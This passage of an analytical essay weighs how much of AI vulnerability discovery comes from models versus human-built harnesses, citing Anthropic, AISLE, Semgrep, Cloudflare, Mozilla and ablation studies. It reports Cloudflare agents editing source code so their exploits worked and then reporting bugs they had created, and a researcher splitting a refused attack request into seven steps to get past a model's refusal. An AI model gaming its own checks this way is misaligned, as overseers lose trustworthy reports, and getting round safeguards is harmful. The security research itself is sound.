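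The file name gives no hint of where the flaw is, because every file gets its turn. Lynch explains that without it Claude Code would find the same vulnerability over and over. For Larkpic, each of the 40 runs would start with 500 questions, so the total would still be 20,000. The loop uses computing time for the whole search, and the only skill it takes is writing a few lines of script.

The results are therefore better evidence about Claude Code than Heelan's experiment is about o3. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Carlini had found five kernel vulnerabilities this way, including a memory overflow in the network file-sharing code that dated from 2003.

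Some human help remains. Carlini picked the kernel, whereas the agents in the July 2026 incident chose their own targets. The contest framing implies that there is a flaw to find, which probably makes the agent more persistent but also more likely to report something doubtful. People also have to check the output, and InfoQ mentions hundreds of further crashes awaiting human validation. When a commenter on the Hacker News thread about *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* complained that an expert had sorted through hundreds of bogus bugs, Lynch replied that nobody knew how many were false, and that 80% or more might be genuine. The run's precision can't be calculated without the number of false reports.

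The loop is also costly, and reducing the cost tends to bring human targeting back. *Finding Security Bugs in OSS with LLMs on a Budget*, a blog post on Carlini's method, proposes using simple rules to select interesting files first, which by the blogger's own estimate could cut the cost by 99% or more while keeping most of the benefit. But whoever writes the rules is again deciding where to look. If a rule favours recently edited files, for instance, the loop would never run on Larkpic's old-format reader.

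### Steering that ends up in a prompt

An operator's help during one run can become part of the instructions for the next. Niels Provos describes such a case in an article for APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. His test case was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, which Anthropic had presented as the oldest flaw found by Mythos Preview. The flaw is in the code for selective acknowledgement (SACK), which lets a computer report which pieces of a transmission have arrived. Provos himself had added this code, including the flaw, to OpenBSD in November 1998.

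He had built a workflow in which one agent decides which specialised agent to start next, using a shared journal and never reading the target's code. He pointed an early version, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, at the old OpenBSD code. The workflow identified the flaw by reading the code but produced no proof of concept, because it couldn't start a copy of OpenBSD in its isolated environment.

Provos then took over and worked with Claude Opus 4.6 directly. With some steering, the model wrote a small fuzzer for the one function involved and found the exact values that trigger the flaw. It then built a test that crashed a complete running copy of OpenBSD. Afterwards, Provos changed the workflow's prompts and journal-keeping based on what he had learned. The agents now test a single function first, then several components together, and run the complete system only for the final proof. He reports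 that the next investigations ran without manual steering.

His expertise was still present in those later runs as text in the prompt, which an autonomy grade doesn't reflect. He had added advice about method, such as "Test one function before you start the whole operating system," which is useful for any target and doesn't give away where a flaw is. Since the model didn't come up with the method in the first run, such advice matters a good deal in judging what the model can do unassisted, but much less in judging whether the system found a particular flaw.

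Provos's article for APNIC also describes exceptions to "without manual steering." In a later search of a widely used media framework, the workflow used Opus 4.6 to find a new vulnerability, but the complete proof required some human guidance because test environments with little memory had hidden the trigger. In another search, the workflow used Z.AI's open-weight model GLM 5.1 to find and confirm an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library. Provos then guided Claude Opus 4.7 through an analysis of how serious the flaw was. When the model refused to write an attack, he divided the task into seven steps, and it completed two before refusing again.

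So the searches appear to have run unaided, but parts of the proof and the severity assessment had help. The OpenBSD case is weak evidence about discovery because Provos knew the answer when he chose the code. The later flaws are better evidence, but he withheld the names of the projects while their maintainers worked on fixes, so outsiders couldn't yet check them. A run on a moderately sized project cost about $150 with Opus and $30 with Sonnet.

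### AISLE's isolated function

The best-known experiment with a strong hint appeared in April 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, tested whether small, cheap models could recognise flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort is the founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

The main test used a flaw in the network file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another operating system. The flaw closely resembles Larkpic's. A function copies a credential from a network packet into a 128-byte array that already contains other data, without checking that the credential fits. The credential can be up to 400 bytes long, and as many as 304 of those bytes can land outside the array. Fort extracted this function and explained in the prompt that it handles credentials from the network and that the length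 comes from the packet. He asked each of eight models once to assess the function's security, without giving them tools.

All eight models found the overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process).

He then asked how an attacker could use the flaw. He told the models which of FreeBSD's protections were missing, and all the models he tested suggested a suitable technique. Next he told them that the full attack needs more than 1,000 bytes while only about 304 fit. Mythos Preview had solved this by spreading the attack over 15 requests. None of the other models proposed that, though several proposed alternatives, which nobody tested. As with the function, he gave the models information that a model building an attack by itself would first have to discover, in this case the size limit.

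The OpenBSD flaw proved harder. The prompt suggested that the models consider what happens when a sequence number passes its maximum and restarts from zero, which nearly describes the flaw, but only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, reconstructed the whole problem in a single request. Kimi K2 found part of it, and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the FreeBSD function, declared the code robust. A hint that is enough to find a missing length check may be far from enough for a flaw that depends on several steps of arithmetic.

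Fort acknowledges most of the obvious limits. He describes the results as an upper bound on how these models would do searching a whole project. He didn't give them tools or let them run code. He doesn't claim that they could discover the FreeBSD flaw and attack it from start to finish, or that Mythos Preview isn't capable. He argues that a good system would narrow the code to such a function anyway, so the system matters more than the model. That argument depends on what the harness can do.

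### From 12 false alarms in 18 to 666 in 1,000

After publication, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran both versions through several models, three times each. The table leaves out a seventh model, Gemma 4 31B, because some of its runs were incomplete.

| Model | Flawed version flagged | Repaired version wrongly flagged |
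|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All six | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

A model's perfect score on the flawed code means little if it also flags the repaired code. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 gave the same verdict on both versions in every run, so their answers did not show whether the flaw was present.

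Imagine using these models to search a program with 1,000 functions, one of them flawed. At the rates in the bottom row, they would flag the flawed function, and also two thirds of the 999 sound ones, which is 666. An expert would have 667 reports to read, one of them real, and the precision would be 0.15%. In general, if p is the share of functions that are flawed, s the share of flawed functions that a model flags and f the share of sound functions that it flags, then

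```
precision = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))
```

If only 1 in 1,000 candidates is vulnerable (p), then even a system that flags every vulnerable one (s = 1) would need its false positive rate (f) to fall to about 1 in 999 for half of its reports to be real.

The figure of 666 isn't a forecast, though, because the two-thirds rate comes from one very unusual function. It copies network data into a small array, and a single added check makes it safe. Most functions in a real program do nothing that looks so dangerous, and some do as little as return a picture's width, so the real rate would be lower. The 12 errors also aren't independent. The most common mistake was to argue that the length could be negative and so pass the check, when FreeBSD stores it as a number that can't be negative. The test was closer to asking six models one hard question three times each than to sampling 18 functions.

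The prompt may also have mattered. Fort concedes that his wording probably nudged the models towards looking for vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare observed more broadly in its own trials that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any. A more neutral question might lower the rate.

In other ways, false positives could be a bigger problem across a whole program. The repaired function contains its own check, but in many programs the check is in a different function, which a model shown one function at a time can't see. Cloudflare also saw more false positives in projects written in memory-unsafe languages, and FreeBSD's kernel is written in one.

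GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes on either version, but three clean runs are too few to show that it solves the problem, since they are compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 63%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs on sound functions without a false alarm. Fort also tested a short piece of Java that appears to put a user's input into a database query but in fact discards it. GPT-OSS-120b wrongly rated this harmless code critical, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20b got it right. A system can also rule out many false alarms by trying to trigger each suspected flaw, but the harness does that work.

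### Whole files and single functions

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, objected that AISLE had given the models too much help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026), published ten days after Anthropic's announcement, argues that recognising a known flaw is far easier than discovering an unknown one, and that a replication means little unless it includes the number of false reports. Semgrep tested this by varying the hint. Five models looked for the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, eight times each, first in the whole file and then in the single function, with a plain instruction to find the vulnerability.

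The models generally did much better when given only the vulnerable function than when given the whole file. With the whole FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in 2 of 8 runs and the other four models never did, although Claude Opus 4.6 reached it in 7 runs after first naming something else. With only the function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the flaw in all 8 runs, and the open-weight Qwen 3.6 Plus did so in 7. With the whole OpenBSD file, the models named the right function as their main finding in 1 of 40 runs. With only the function, Opus 4.6 explained at least two of the flaw's three components every time, but Gemini missed the flaw every time.

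These results support the objection, but not quite as Semgrep put it. The article opens by claiming that no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints", and attributes AISLE's success to a precise description of how the flaws worked. That is a reasonable complaint for OpenBSD, but for FreeBSD three leading models needed only to be given the right function, not a description of the flaw. They fell short of Semgrep's top grade because it also required them to state how far the overflow could reach. So choosing the function was the decisive hint, and AISLE's added context probably mattered less for those models. DeepSeek R1 may be an exception, since it recognised the flaw every time for AISLE and did badly here, but three of its eight answers were empty and Semgrep's counts for it are inconsistent.

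The instruction also told the models that the file contained a vulnerability. The experiment therefore measures how often they found it, but doesn't show what they would report about a file without one.

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported two replications, one by AISLE and the other by Vidoc Security, which, like AISLE, sells tools for finding vulnerabilities. The headline credits small open models, but only AISLE used them. Vidoc ran two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, inside an open-source coding agent called opencode.

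Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a weaker hint than AISLE's. People chose the file based on flaws that Anthropic had already published. The model then divided the file into pieces, and a separate agent examined each piece and could consult the rest of the project. The FreeBSD file had 42 pieces, and the flawed function was the 30th. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts, as well as a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, that could make forged certificates look trustworthy. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, but GPT-5.4 never did. Both models got only partway on flaws in the video software FFmpeg and in wolfSSL, another cryptography library.

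In Semgrep's test, Opus 4.6 received the whole OpenBSD file at once and missed the flaw in all eight runs. When Vidoc's procedure divided the file and sent an agent to each piece, the same model found the flaw in all three runs. Three runs are few and the two set-ups differ in other ways, but it seems that software can do much of the narrowing from a file to a function. Vidoc's experiment still relied on the published answers to narrow the whole operating system to that file.

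Vidoc Security kept the cost below $30 per file but didn't publish how many false reports came from the other pieces. If only one in ten of the other 41 FreeBSD agents had made a false report, a reader who didn't know Anthropic's answer would have faced about four false reports for every real one.

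## What experts build into the harness

Vidoc Security's software divided a file into pieces and sent an agent to each, a job that a reviewer would otherwise do by hand. Somebody had decided the job was worth doing and written code for it, and every later run benefited. Much of a harness consists of decisions like this. Some take security expertise and others only patient programming, so the size of a harness is a poor guide to the expertise in it.

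Harnesses for finding vulnerabilities vary a good deal, but most have some version of the parts below.

| Part | Its job for Larkpic | What the builder had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Container and build | Holds a running copy, compiled with AddressSanitizer | How to build the program, and how real users configure it |
| Tools | Let the model read files, run Larkpic and use a debugger | Which tools suit this kind of target |
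| Choice of where to look | Ranks the 40 files | Where untrusted data enters a program |
| Parallel attempts | Starts an agent on each file | Little about security |
| Crash detection | Opens the agent's picture and looks for a memory error | What counts as proof |
| Second model | Reads the report and tries to refute it | Which flaws matter, and to whom |
| Removal of duplicates | Merges two reports of the same caption overflow | When two reports share a cause |

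### The build and the tools

Carlini and colleagues put each project and its source code in a container, an isolated environment where an agent can run the target without affecting anything else. The containers had no internet connection. This setup can be routine for an open-source library, but it was much harder for Bajaj and colleagues, whose targets included Windows drivers, most of which come without source code. They found that models did badly on raw machine code, so they used a decompiler to turn it back into something like C.

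They then had to improve the decompiler. They made it infer variable types throughout a program, loaded definitions specific to the Windows kernel, and had a model give functions and variables meaningful names. Better type information reduced the agents' false hypotheses. Every run on a driver therefore benefits from somebody's knowledge of Windows, even if the prompt doesn't mention it.

Sometimes an agent lacks physical equipment. While checking a suspected flaw in the firmware of a small device, one agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, recommended brands and models, and needed them to handle the devices. Agents at Cloudflare enter such requests in a "wishlist", and the task runs again once a person has supplied what was missing. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports 25,472 entries across 128 code repositories. One agent requested a FreeBSD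 machine to confirm a proof of concept.

Whoever builds a test environment also has to decide what an attacker can do. Firefox runs web pages in a restricted process called a sandbox, so that a malicious page can't easily reach the rest of the computer. When Mozilla has a model look for a way out, it lets the model change only the Firefox code that runs inside the sandbox, because an attacker who had taken over that process could do the same. Someone who didn't understand the browser might forbid all changes and miss real escapes, or allow any change and collect escapes that wouldn't work in a real attack.

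Experts can also guess wrongly about which tools will help. Cloudflare connected Semgrep's code scanner to its harness, but the agents that looked for flaws never used it in a month of runs. The biggest improvement came from giving those agents a place to compile and crash programs. In one of Bajaj and colleagues' runs, the decompiler was accidentally off, and the model used a basic disassembler instead and still found problems.

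*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes a harness that adds professional testing methods. Each agent tests web applications for one family of flaws. It follows a written procedure, looks for several signs of a flaw before confirming it, and works with named accounts for two ordinary users and an administrator. The accounts matter because a common flaw lets one user read another's data, and an agent that loses track of who is logged in can't test for it. The agents had the same outside tools as a version without the procedures.

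### Where to look, and how many times

To find bugs with Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues first asked the model to rank each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. Agents then started on the highest-ranked files, one agent per file. Once someone has thought of ranking the files, they can write the instruction without knowing the project, so most of the knowledge about which files are dangerous has to come from the model.

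Mozilla relies more on its own people, using human judgement and automated signals to direct the system to particular files and functions. In the core of its prompt, Mozilla then tells the agent that a bug exists in that part of the code and asks for the bug and a test case. On XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems, Bajaj and colleagues combined a list of modules with a list of flaw types and gave each run one module and one flaw type. For Larkpic, with 40 files and 20 types of flaw, the same method would take 800 runs. Cloudflare started with about ten types of attack, but its scouting agents can invent others to suit a repository. A later stage creates new tasks wherever a combination of code area and attack type has had little attention.

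Running many attempts in parallel takes less security knowledge than the rest of the harness but accounts for much of the cost. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Cloudflare reports that one run of its first version caught only about half of the bugs that several runs caught, and mostly the simpler ones. It now saves the result of every stage in a database, so a crash loses one task instead of five hours of work. This work is ordinary software engineering, but the system would find less without it.

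### Proof, a second opinion and duplicates

For memory errors, experts don't have to build crash detection because AddressSanitizer provides it. Anthropic used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to search Firefox and submitted 112 bugs, all of them real. Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify, and partly because their team had long experience exploiting them and could check the results efficiently. So the team used some of its expertise to choose a kind of flaw for which a simple harness would work.

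For other targets, somebody has to design the checks. Bajaj and colleagues found that most of the agents' hypotheses about Windows drivers were false. They added dynamic symbolic execution, which treats some of a program's inputs as unknowns and calculates whether any values could lead to the suspected error. This eliminated many hypotheses in which the agents had missed a check elsewhere in the code, but a person still had to triage the rest.

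Cloudflare's agents sometimes edited the source code to make their own exploits work, then reported the bugs they had created. The harness now tests every proof of concept against an unmodified copy of the code. Before filing a finding, an agent must also state who the attacker is and which security boundary the flaw crosses. This prevents reports that, for example, a user with permission to write to a database can write to it. People develop rules like these by reading bad reports and working out what was wrong with them.

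A second model can then judge what the crash check can't, such as whether a bug matters. Anthropic gives the bug report to a fresh Mythos Preview agent and asks, "Can you please confirm if it's real and interesting?" Cloudflare uses a more elaborate process, in which one agent tries to disprove each finding and can't file any of its own. A different model then uses Cloudflare's internal documents and configuration, which no model could know from training, to decide whether an attacker could reach each remaining flaw in the live service.

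Removing duplicates requires deciding whether two different-looking reports describe the same mistake. Cloudflare's system for judging findings held 13,841 reports. Checking every pair would take almost 96 million comparisons, so ordinary code first shortlists reports that share files, functions or rare words, and an agent considers only those. This step removed 5,442 duplicates. Another 1,154 reports belonged to the wrong repository or posed little risk, which left 7,245 for Cloudflare's engineers. Without this step, the announced number could have been nearly twice as large.

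### Rules that discard real flaws

People can also build mistakes into a harness. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, examined twelve open-source harnesses, two of which he helps to maintain, and found 13 kinds of fixed step that can lose a real vulnerability. Some harnesses read only files with familiar extensions. If Larkpic's developers had given the old-format reader an unusual extension, such a harness would never pass the file to the model. Evron made one test file that six of the harnesses dropped before its code reached the model, five of them without notice.

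Other rules apply after the model has answered. Three harnesses require the answer in an exact format and treat anything else as "no vulnerability". Another, raptor, downgrades any finding, even a correct one, that no conventional analysis tool supports. Evron confirmed this in six runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Evron notes that a report with no findings looks the same whether the code is sound, the model missed the flaw or the harness dropped it. An operator who attributes every miss to the model will therefore underestimate its ability. The harness's rules usually exist to save money or cut false alarms, so a rule that improves a system's precision can also hide some of what the model found.

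### Four harnesses and the people behind them

| Harness | What people built or assembled | Builders | Published human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's for Mythos Preview | Container, Claude Code, one-paragraph prompt, file ranking, checking agent | A small team ran the search | Several weeks, not given in hours |
| Mozilla's for Firefox | Harness on top of existing fuzzing machinery, plus duplicate removal, triage and bug tracking | Over 100 people contributed code to the whole effort, fixes included | A few months, not given in hours |
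| AIxCC finalists' | Complete systems that combined conventional tools with models | Competing teams | No hours given; no human help during the contest |
| Bajaj and colleagues' | A five-phase workflow with different tools for each target | Six authors at Arizona State University | No hours given |

Anthropic's harness is the simplest of the four. Its prompt amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program", and Carlini and colleagues say that almost all the vulnerabilities they found needed no human intervention after that. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training have asked the model to find a serious flaw in the evening and had a working exploit by morning. But the harness also includes Claude Code and AddressSanitizer, which are both substantial pieces of software.

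Mozilla's harness has a longer history. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox over two weeks in February 2026. Mozilla fixed those and then built its own harness. Engineers began by watching the agents in a terminal and adjusting the prompts and logic. Once the results were good, they spread the work over many temporary machines, each with one target file. They also worked closely with the Firefox developers who received the bugs. The pipeline was therefore ready when Mythos Preview arrived, and the model identified 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. The figure of over 100 people includes those who wrote and reviewed fixes, so it overstates the number who built the harness.

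In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), teams built systems to find and repair software vulnerabilities. The systems had to work alone once the contest began, so an autonomy grade for the run would leave out the work people did in the months before the August 2025 finals. Bajaj and colleagues recall that teams at first relied more on traditional techniques than on AI because the models were weak, but used much more AI by the finals. Lbath and colleagues classify results as benchmark evidence when the organisers planted the flaws. The finalists also found 18 zero-days in real open-source software.

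In Bajaj and colleagues' work, the human work varied with the target and continued during the runs. In the Linux kernel, an agent directed a fuzzer towards related functions in the code that combines several network connections into one, and the fuzzer produced a crash. The agent spent several hours tracing the crash to a packet buffer that the kernel could release twice, then wrote a proof of concept without manual effort. For two days, a kernel safety check stopped every attempt the agent made to exploit the flaw. A human expert then saw that an unrelated networking feature could delay the second release, and after more advice about memory the agent finished the exploit, which won the team a $10,000 bounty. The expert deserves a large share of the credit for the exploit but much less for finding the flaw, so the two should be credited separately.

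### Human hours per confirmed finding

An announcement that gives a small amount of human work per vulnerability may be averaging the harness away. If a team spends S hours on set-up, confirms N findings and spends h hours of human time on each, then

```
effort per confirmed finding = S / N + h
```

Suppose a team spends 500 hours building a harness for image libraries. Each confirmed finding takes another two hours, one to check the report and one to write to the maintainer. With 10 findings, the effort is 500/10 + 2 = 52 hours per finding, and setup accounts for 96% of it. With 1,000 findings, the effort is 500/1,000 + 2 = 2.5 hours per finding, and setup accounts for 20%.

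The average set-up time per finding understates the harness's contribution in the second case, because it falls as the harness makes more findings possible. A team that skipped the set-up to save half an hour per finding might get no findings, if the model couldn't run the libraries, or many unproven reports. If only one report in 20 were real, people would spend 20 hours reading for every confirmed finding and one more writing to the maintainer. That makes 21,000 hours for 1,000 findings, compared with 2,500 for the team that built the harness.

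Cloudflare comes closest to providing real numbers. It began with a skill, a file of instructions for a coding agent, of about 450 lines. Expanding it into a system covering 128 repositories took about six weeks. Cloudflare doesn't say how many people worked on it, but even ten engineers working full time would have spent only 2,400 hours, or 20 minutes for each of the 7,245 findings that reached its teams. This figure covers only S/N, and it is rough because engineers might still reject some findings that passed the automated checks.

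The result also depends on when the count starts, because Mozilla built on fuzzing infrastructure it already had. The harness appears to have taken little work if the count starts in February 2026, and far more if it includes the years spent on fuzzing. Neither count is wrong, but the first is little help to other companies in estimating the work of starting from nothing.

### System or model?

AISLE, which ran the previous section's test of small models on one FreeBSD function, argues that the system deserves most of the credit. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort compares finding a flaw to finding lost keys in a huge building, where a genius might guess the right room but a hundred competent people can check every room. He adds that Anthropic's own method, which ranks files and runs agents in parallel, is also a system. As evidence, he cites AISLE's public record. OpenSSL,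 which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 23 zero-days over three releases between September 2025 and April 2026, and AISLE received credit for 20. On FreeBSD, he counts three CVE records each for AISLE and Anthropic.

Anthropic's evidence that the model deserves the credit is that Carlini and colleagues used essentially the same simple harness as in their earlier searches but got very different results with a different model. In a separate test on about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects, they graded each crash from 1 to 5 by severity. Opus 4.6 reached grade 3 only once, while Mythos Preview reached grade 5, complete control of the program's execution, on ten targets. Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

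Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims, but the claims conflict less than they seem to. Fort is talking about finding flaws, and he grants that Mythos Preview is almost certainly much more powerful in general. Anthropic's most striking comparisons are about exploiting flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, makes the same distinction and calls Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development. The remaining dispute is about finding flaws.

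Neither side's evidence settles much there. The CVE counts come from different searches, with unknown budgets and different models. They also leave out unpublished findings, as Fort acknowledges, and when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of its findings. Fort also mentions that some of AISLE's models are derived from open-source ones and fine-tuned by security professionals. Fine-tuning is further training, so some of the expertise he credits to the system may be in the model itself.

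Anthropic's comparison shows that a better model can do much more with the same harness, but not that the harness was unnecessary, because every model had one. The more useful conclusion is that the harness contained little knowledge about particular targets. Fort is right that ranking files and running agents in parallel makes a system, but its instructions would fit on a page and work unchanged on Larkpic.

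Mozilla attributes the sudden improvement in its results to more capable models and better techniques for steering and filtering them. Its harness had already found many serious flaws with Opus 4.6. Swapping in a better model was trivial and improved bug finding, test cases and explanations.

If a harness and a model multiply each other's effect, there may be no fixed way to divide the credit between them. For example, an old model in a simple harness might find 2 flaws, while upgrading either one raises the number to 10 and upgrading both raises it to 50. Counting the model's upgrade first credits the model with 8 of the 48 extra flaws and the harness with 40. Counting the harness's upgrade first reverses the figures, and both calculations are accurate.

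### When an AI writes the harness

Anthropic's and AISLE's harnesses have human builders who can be credited, but in *MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) an agent develops the harness from a starting version that people supply. That version is a 151-line Python file that presents one function to a model, asks it to reason in set steps and extracts its verdict. A second agent, the optimiser, then rewrites the file. It can see all the earlier versions, their scores and their individual mistakes. Each new version goes to a fresh detector, which sees only the harness and one function, not the answers. The process ends after a set number of rounds or when the harness stops improving.

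The score is based on 202 pairs, each containing a flawed function and its repaired version. A detector gets credit for a pair only if it flags the flawed function and clears the repaired one, so it earns nothing by calling everything vulnerable, which spoiled several models' results on the FreeBSD function. Ceka and colleagues then tested the finished harnesses on 430 other pairs that the optimiser had not used, after removing five that also appeared in the first set.

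DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most on the new pairs, at 25.8 percentage points. A harness developed with Claude Opus 4.6 also helped the later Claude Opus 5, which gained 14.7 points. Ceka and colleagues describe that gain as a factor of 1.7, which implies that Opus 5 went from getting roughly 21% of pairs right to 36%, so it still failed on most of them. The test is also much narrower than a search of real software, because the detector has no tools and someone has already picked out the function.

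Some of the credit for the improvement belongs to people. The optimiser learned from pairs whose answers people already knew, many of them drawn from public collections of real flaws that developers had found and fixed one at a time. Ceka and colleagues chose the examples, the scoring rule and the starting file. So their expertise enters as worked examples instead of written rules, and it is harder to see because no line of the final harness is credited to an expert.

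The case is different when an agent writes part of the harness using only the target. Cloudflare's scouting agents read a repository and list likely attacks, with no labelled answers for that repository. If a model built the entire harness this way from a generic instruction, the harness would be hard to call expert-built, and it would be much better evidence of unassisted capability. Opus 5's improvement doesn't fit that description, because Opus 5 used a harness that another model had developed from labelled examples.

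### When anyone can download one

Evron's twelve harnesses are all open source, and their makers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Cisco, Visa and Capital One. Cloudflare has released a lightly cleaned-up version of its original skill, and Ceka and colleagues have published their code. Somebody who downloads one of these spends almost none of the set-up hours in the formula above, because the builder has already done that work for everyone who uses the harness.

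If a person with no security training downloads a harness, types "Larkpic" and receives a working proof of concept, that is good evidence of what untrained people can do with public tools, and it may be the most important evidence for anyone worried about attackers. But it is weak evidence of what the model could do unassisted, because the harness contains an expert's decisions.

The precedent of fuzzers suggests giving recognition to the person who ran the tool, which seems fair when the harness works on any target. It seems less fair when the harness contains the decisive hint. Suppose the harness included a rule to look for missing length checks in the code that picture libraries use to read old formats. The user who typed "Larkpic" chose the target, but the person who wrote the rule came much closer to the flaw, without ever having heard of Larkpic.

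A downloaded harness also comes without much of what surrounds it in a large organisation. Mozilla says a harness may be reusable but the full pipeline is specific to Firefox. An outsider who ran the same harness on Firefox would lack Mozilla's signals about where to look and its engineers' judgment about which reports were worth pursuing.

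## Experiments that separate the model's share from the harness's

Anthropic's searches with two models in nearly the same harness showed how much a better model can add. To measure the harness's contribution, an experimenter keeps the model the same and changes the software around it. The simplest such experiment is an ablation, in which the experimenter removes one part of the system, such as the crash detector or the list of flaw types in the prompt, and repeats the search to see how much the result depends on that part.

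Either experiment can mislead on its own, because the value of a harness may depend on the model inside it. A table of the numbers of flaws found in the previous section's invented example shows this.

| | Simple harness | Better harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 | 10 |
| New model | 10 | 50 |

With the better harness, the old model finds 8 more flaws and the new model finds 40 more. The interaction is the difference between those effects, 32 flaws. If the bottom-right cell were 18, the harness would add 8 finds to either model and the interaction would be zero. If it were 12, the interaction would be negative, because each upgrade would make the other partly unnecessary. An experimenter who tested only the old model would report that the better harness helps find 8 more flaws.

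The interaction between model and harness also depends on whether gains are measured as differences or ratios. In ratios, each upgrade multiplies the result by five whichever comes first, so there is no interaction. When somebody claims that a harness helps weaker models more, it matters whether they mean a larger increase in the number of flaws found or a larger percentage increase.

The cleanest design tests every model with every harness. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026), a study from outside security, describes a test of two systems with two models each. Five people scored the twelve outputs without knowing which combination had produced them, and generating the outputs took less than six minutes. Searching a codebase can cost around $100 per run with a leading model, so security researchers tend to skip some combinations.

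### One codebase, 24 configurations

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, searched for vulnerabilities in a working product that forwards requests to several language model providers. They use the pseudonym Conduit for it because some of its flaws are still unpatched. The models may have seen its public source code in training, but nobody had published the vulnerabilities when the search took place.

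The harness was DeepSec, an open-source tool from Vercel. It picks out suspicious files by matching patterns in their text, which gave about 150 files here. An agent then reviews them, and the same model rechecks the findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde added a review by a model from a different family and required a working proof for each new finding. They tested 24 configurations, each pairing a model with an agent program, and ran each one twice.

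The 24 configurations found 265 distinct vulnerabilities. The best, which used the model GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60.4%). Another model could often find a flaw that one model missed, and 38 of the 265 were found with only one model. Some of these differences are due to chance, since an average run found only 68% to 91% of what the same model found in two runs. With more runs, fewer flaws would probably be unique to one model. Maintainers also haven't assessed the 265 vulnerabilities, and they might accept some as known risks.

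Galea Curmi and Wilde point out that this comparison doesn't separate the model from the harness. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in the software behind Claude Code, and others in other agent programs. But 15 of the 24 models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that lets a model run commands, and their averages ranged from 11.5 to 121 vulnerabilities per run. Conditions weren't identical because the models had different hosting providers, but the choice of model changed the result tenfold with nearly the same harness.

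### An engineered prompt and a call graph

In the ablation, Galea Curmi and Wilde tested four models and changed only what the reviewing agent saw. The minimal prompt is a request for a security review, a few sentences long. DeepSec's engineered prompt adds an instruction to think like an attacker, about 27 categories of flaw, rules for judging severity and advice on avoiding false alarms. The third version adds a call graph, which shows the calls between functions and where outside data enters. The analysis tool CodeQL produces it automatically. The figures are vulnerabilities per run, averaged over two runs.

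| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and call graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

The headline result compares the first and last columns of figures. Gemma gained 96%, GLM-5.1 38%, Composer 20% and GPT-5.5 nothing. Galea Curmi and Wilde conclude from this that the benefit shrinks as models get stronger. But the gains in number of vulnerabilities don't decline steadily. Gemma gained 12.5, GLM-5.1 11.5, Composer 14.5 and GPT-5.5 none.

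The middle column matters more for apportioning credit. The engineered prompt alone helped all four models, and adding the call graph to it helped only Gemma. For Composer and GLM-5.1, the headline gain came from text that people wrote, and adding the graph reduced it.

It is unclear how much the graph hurt. The engineered-prompt figures come from the 24-way comparison, and for GLM-5.1 those runs cost $70.80 each, compared with $24.10 once the graph was added. A longer prompt shouldn't make a run cheaper, so either the agent did less work in the later runs or the billing differed. Results also varied a lot between runs. GLM-5.1 with the graph found 29 vulnerabilities in one run and 55 in the other.

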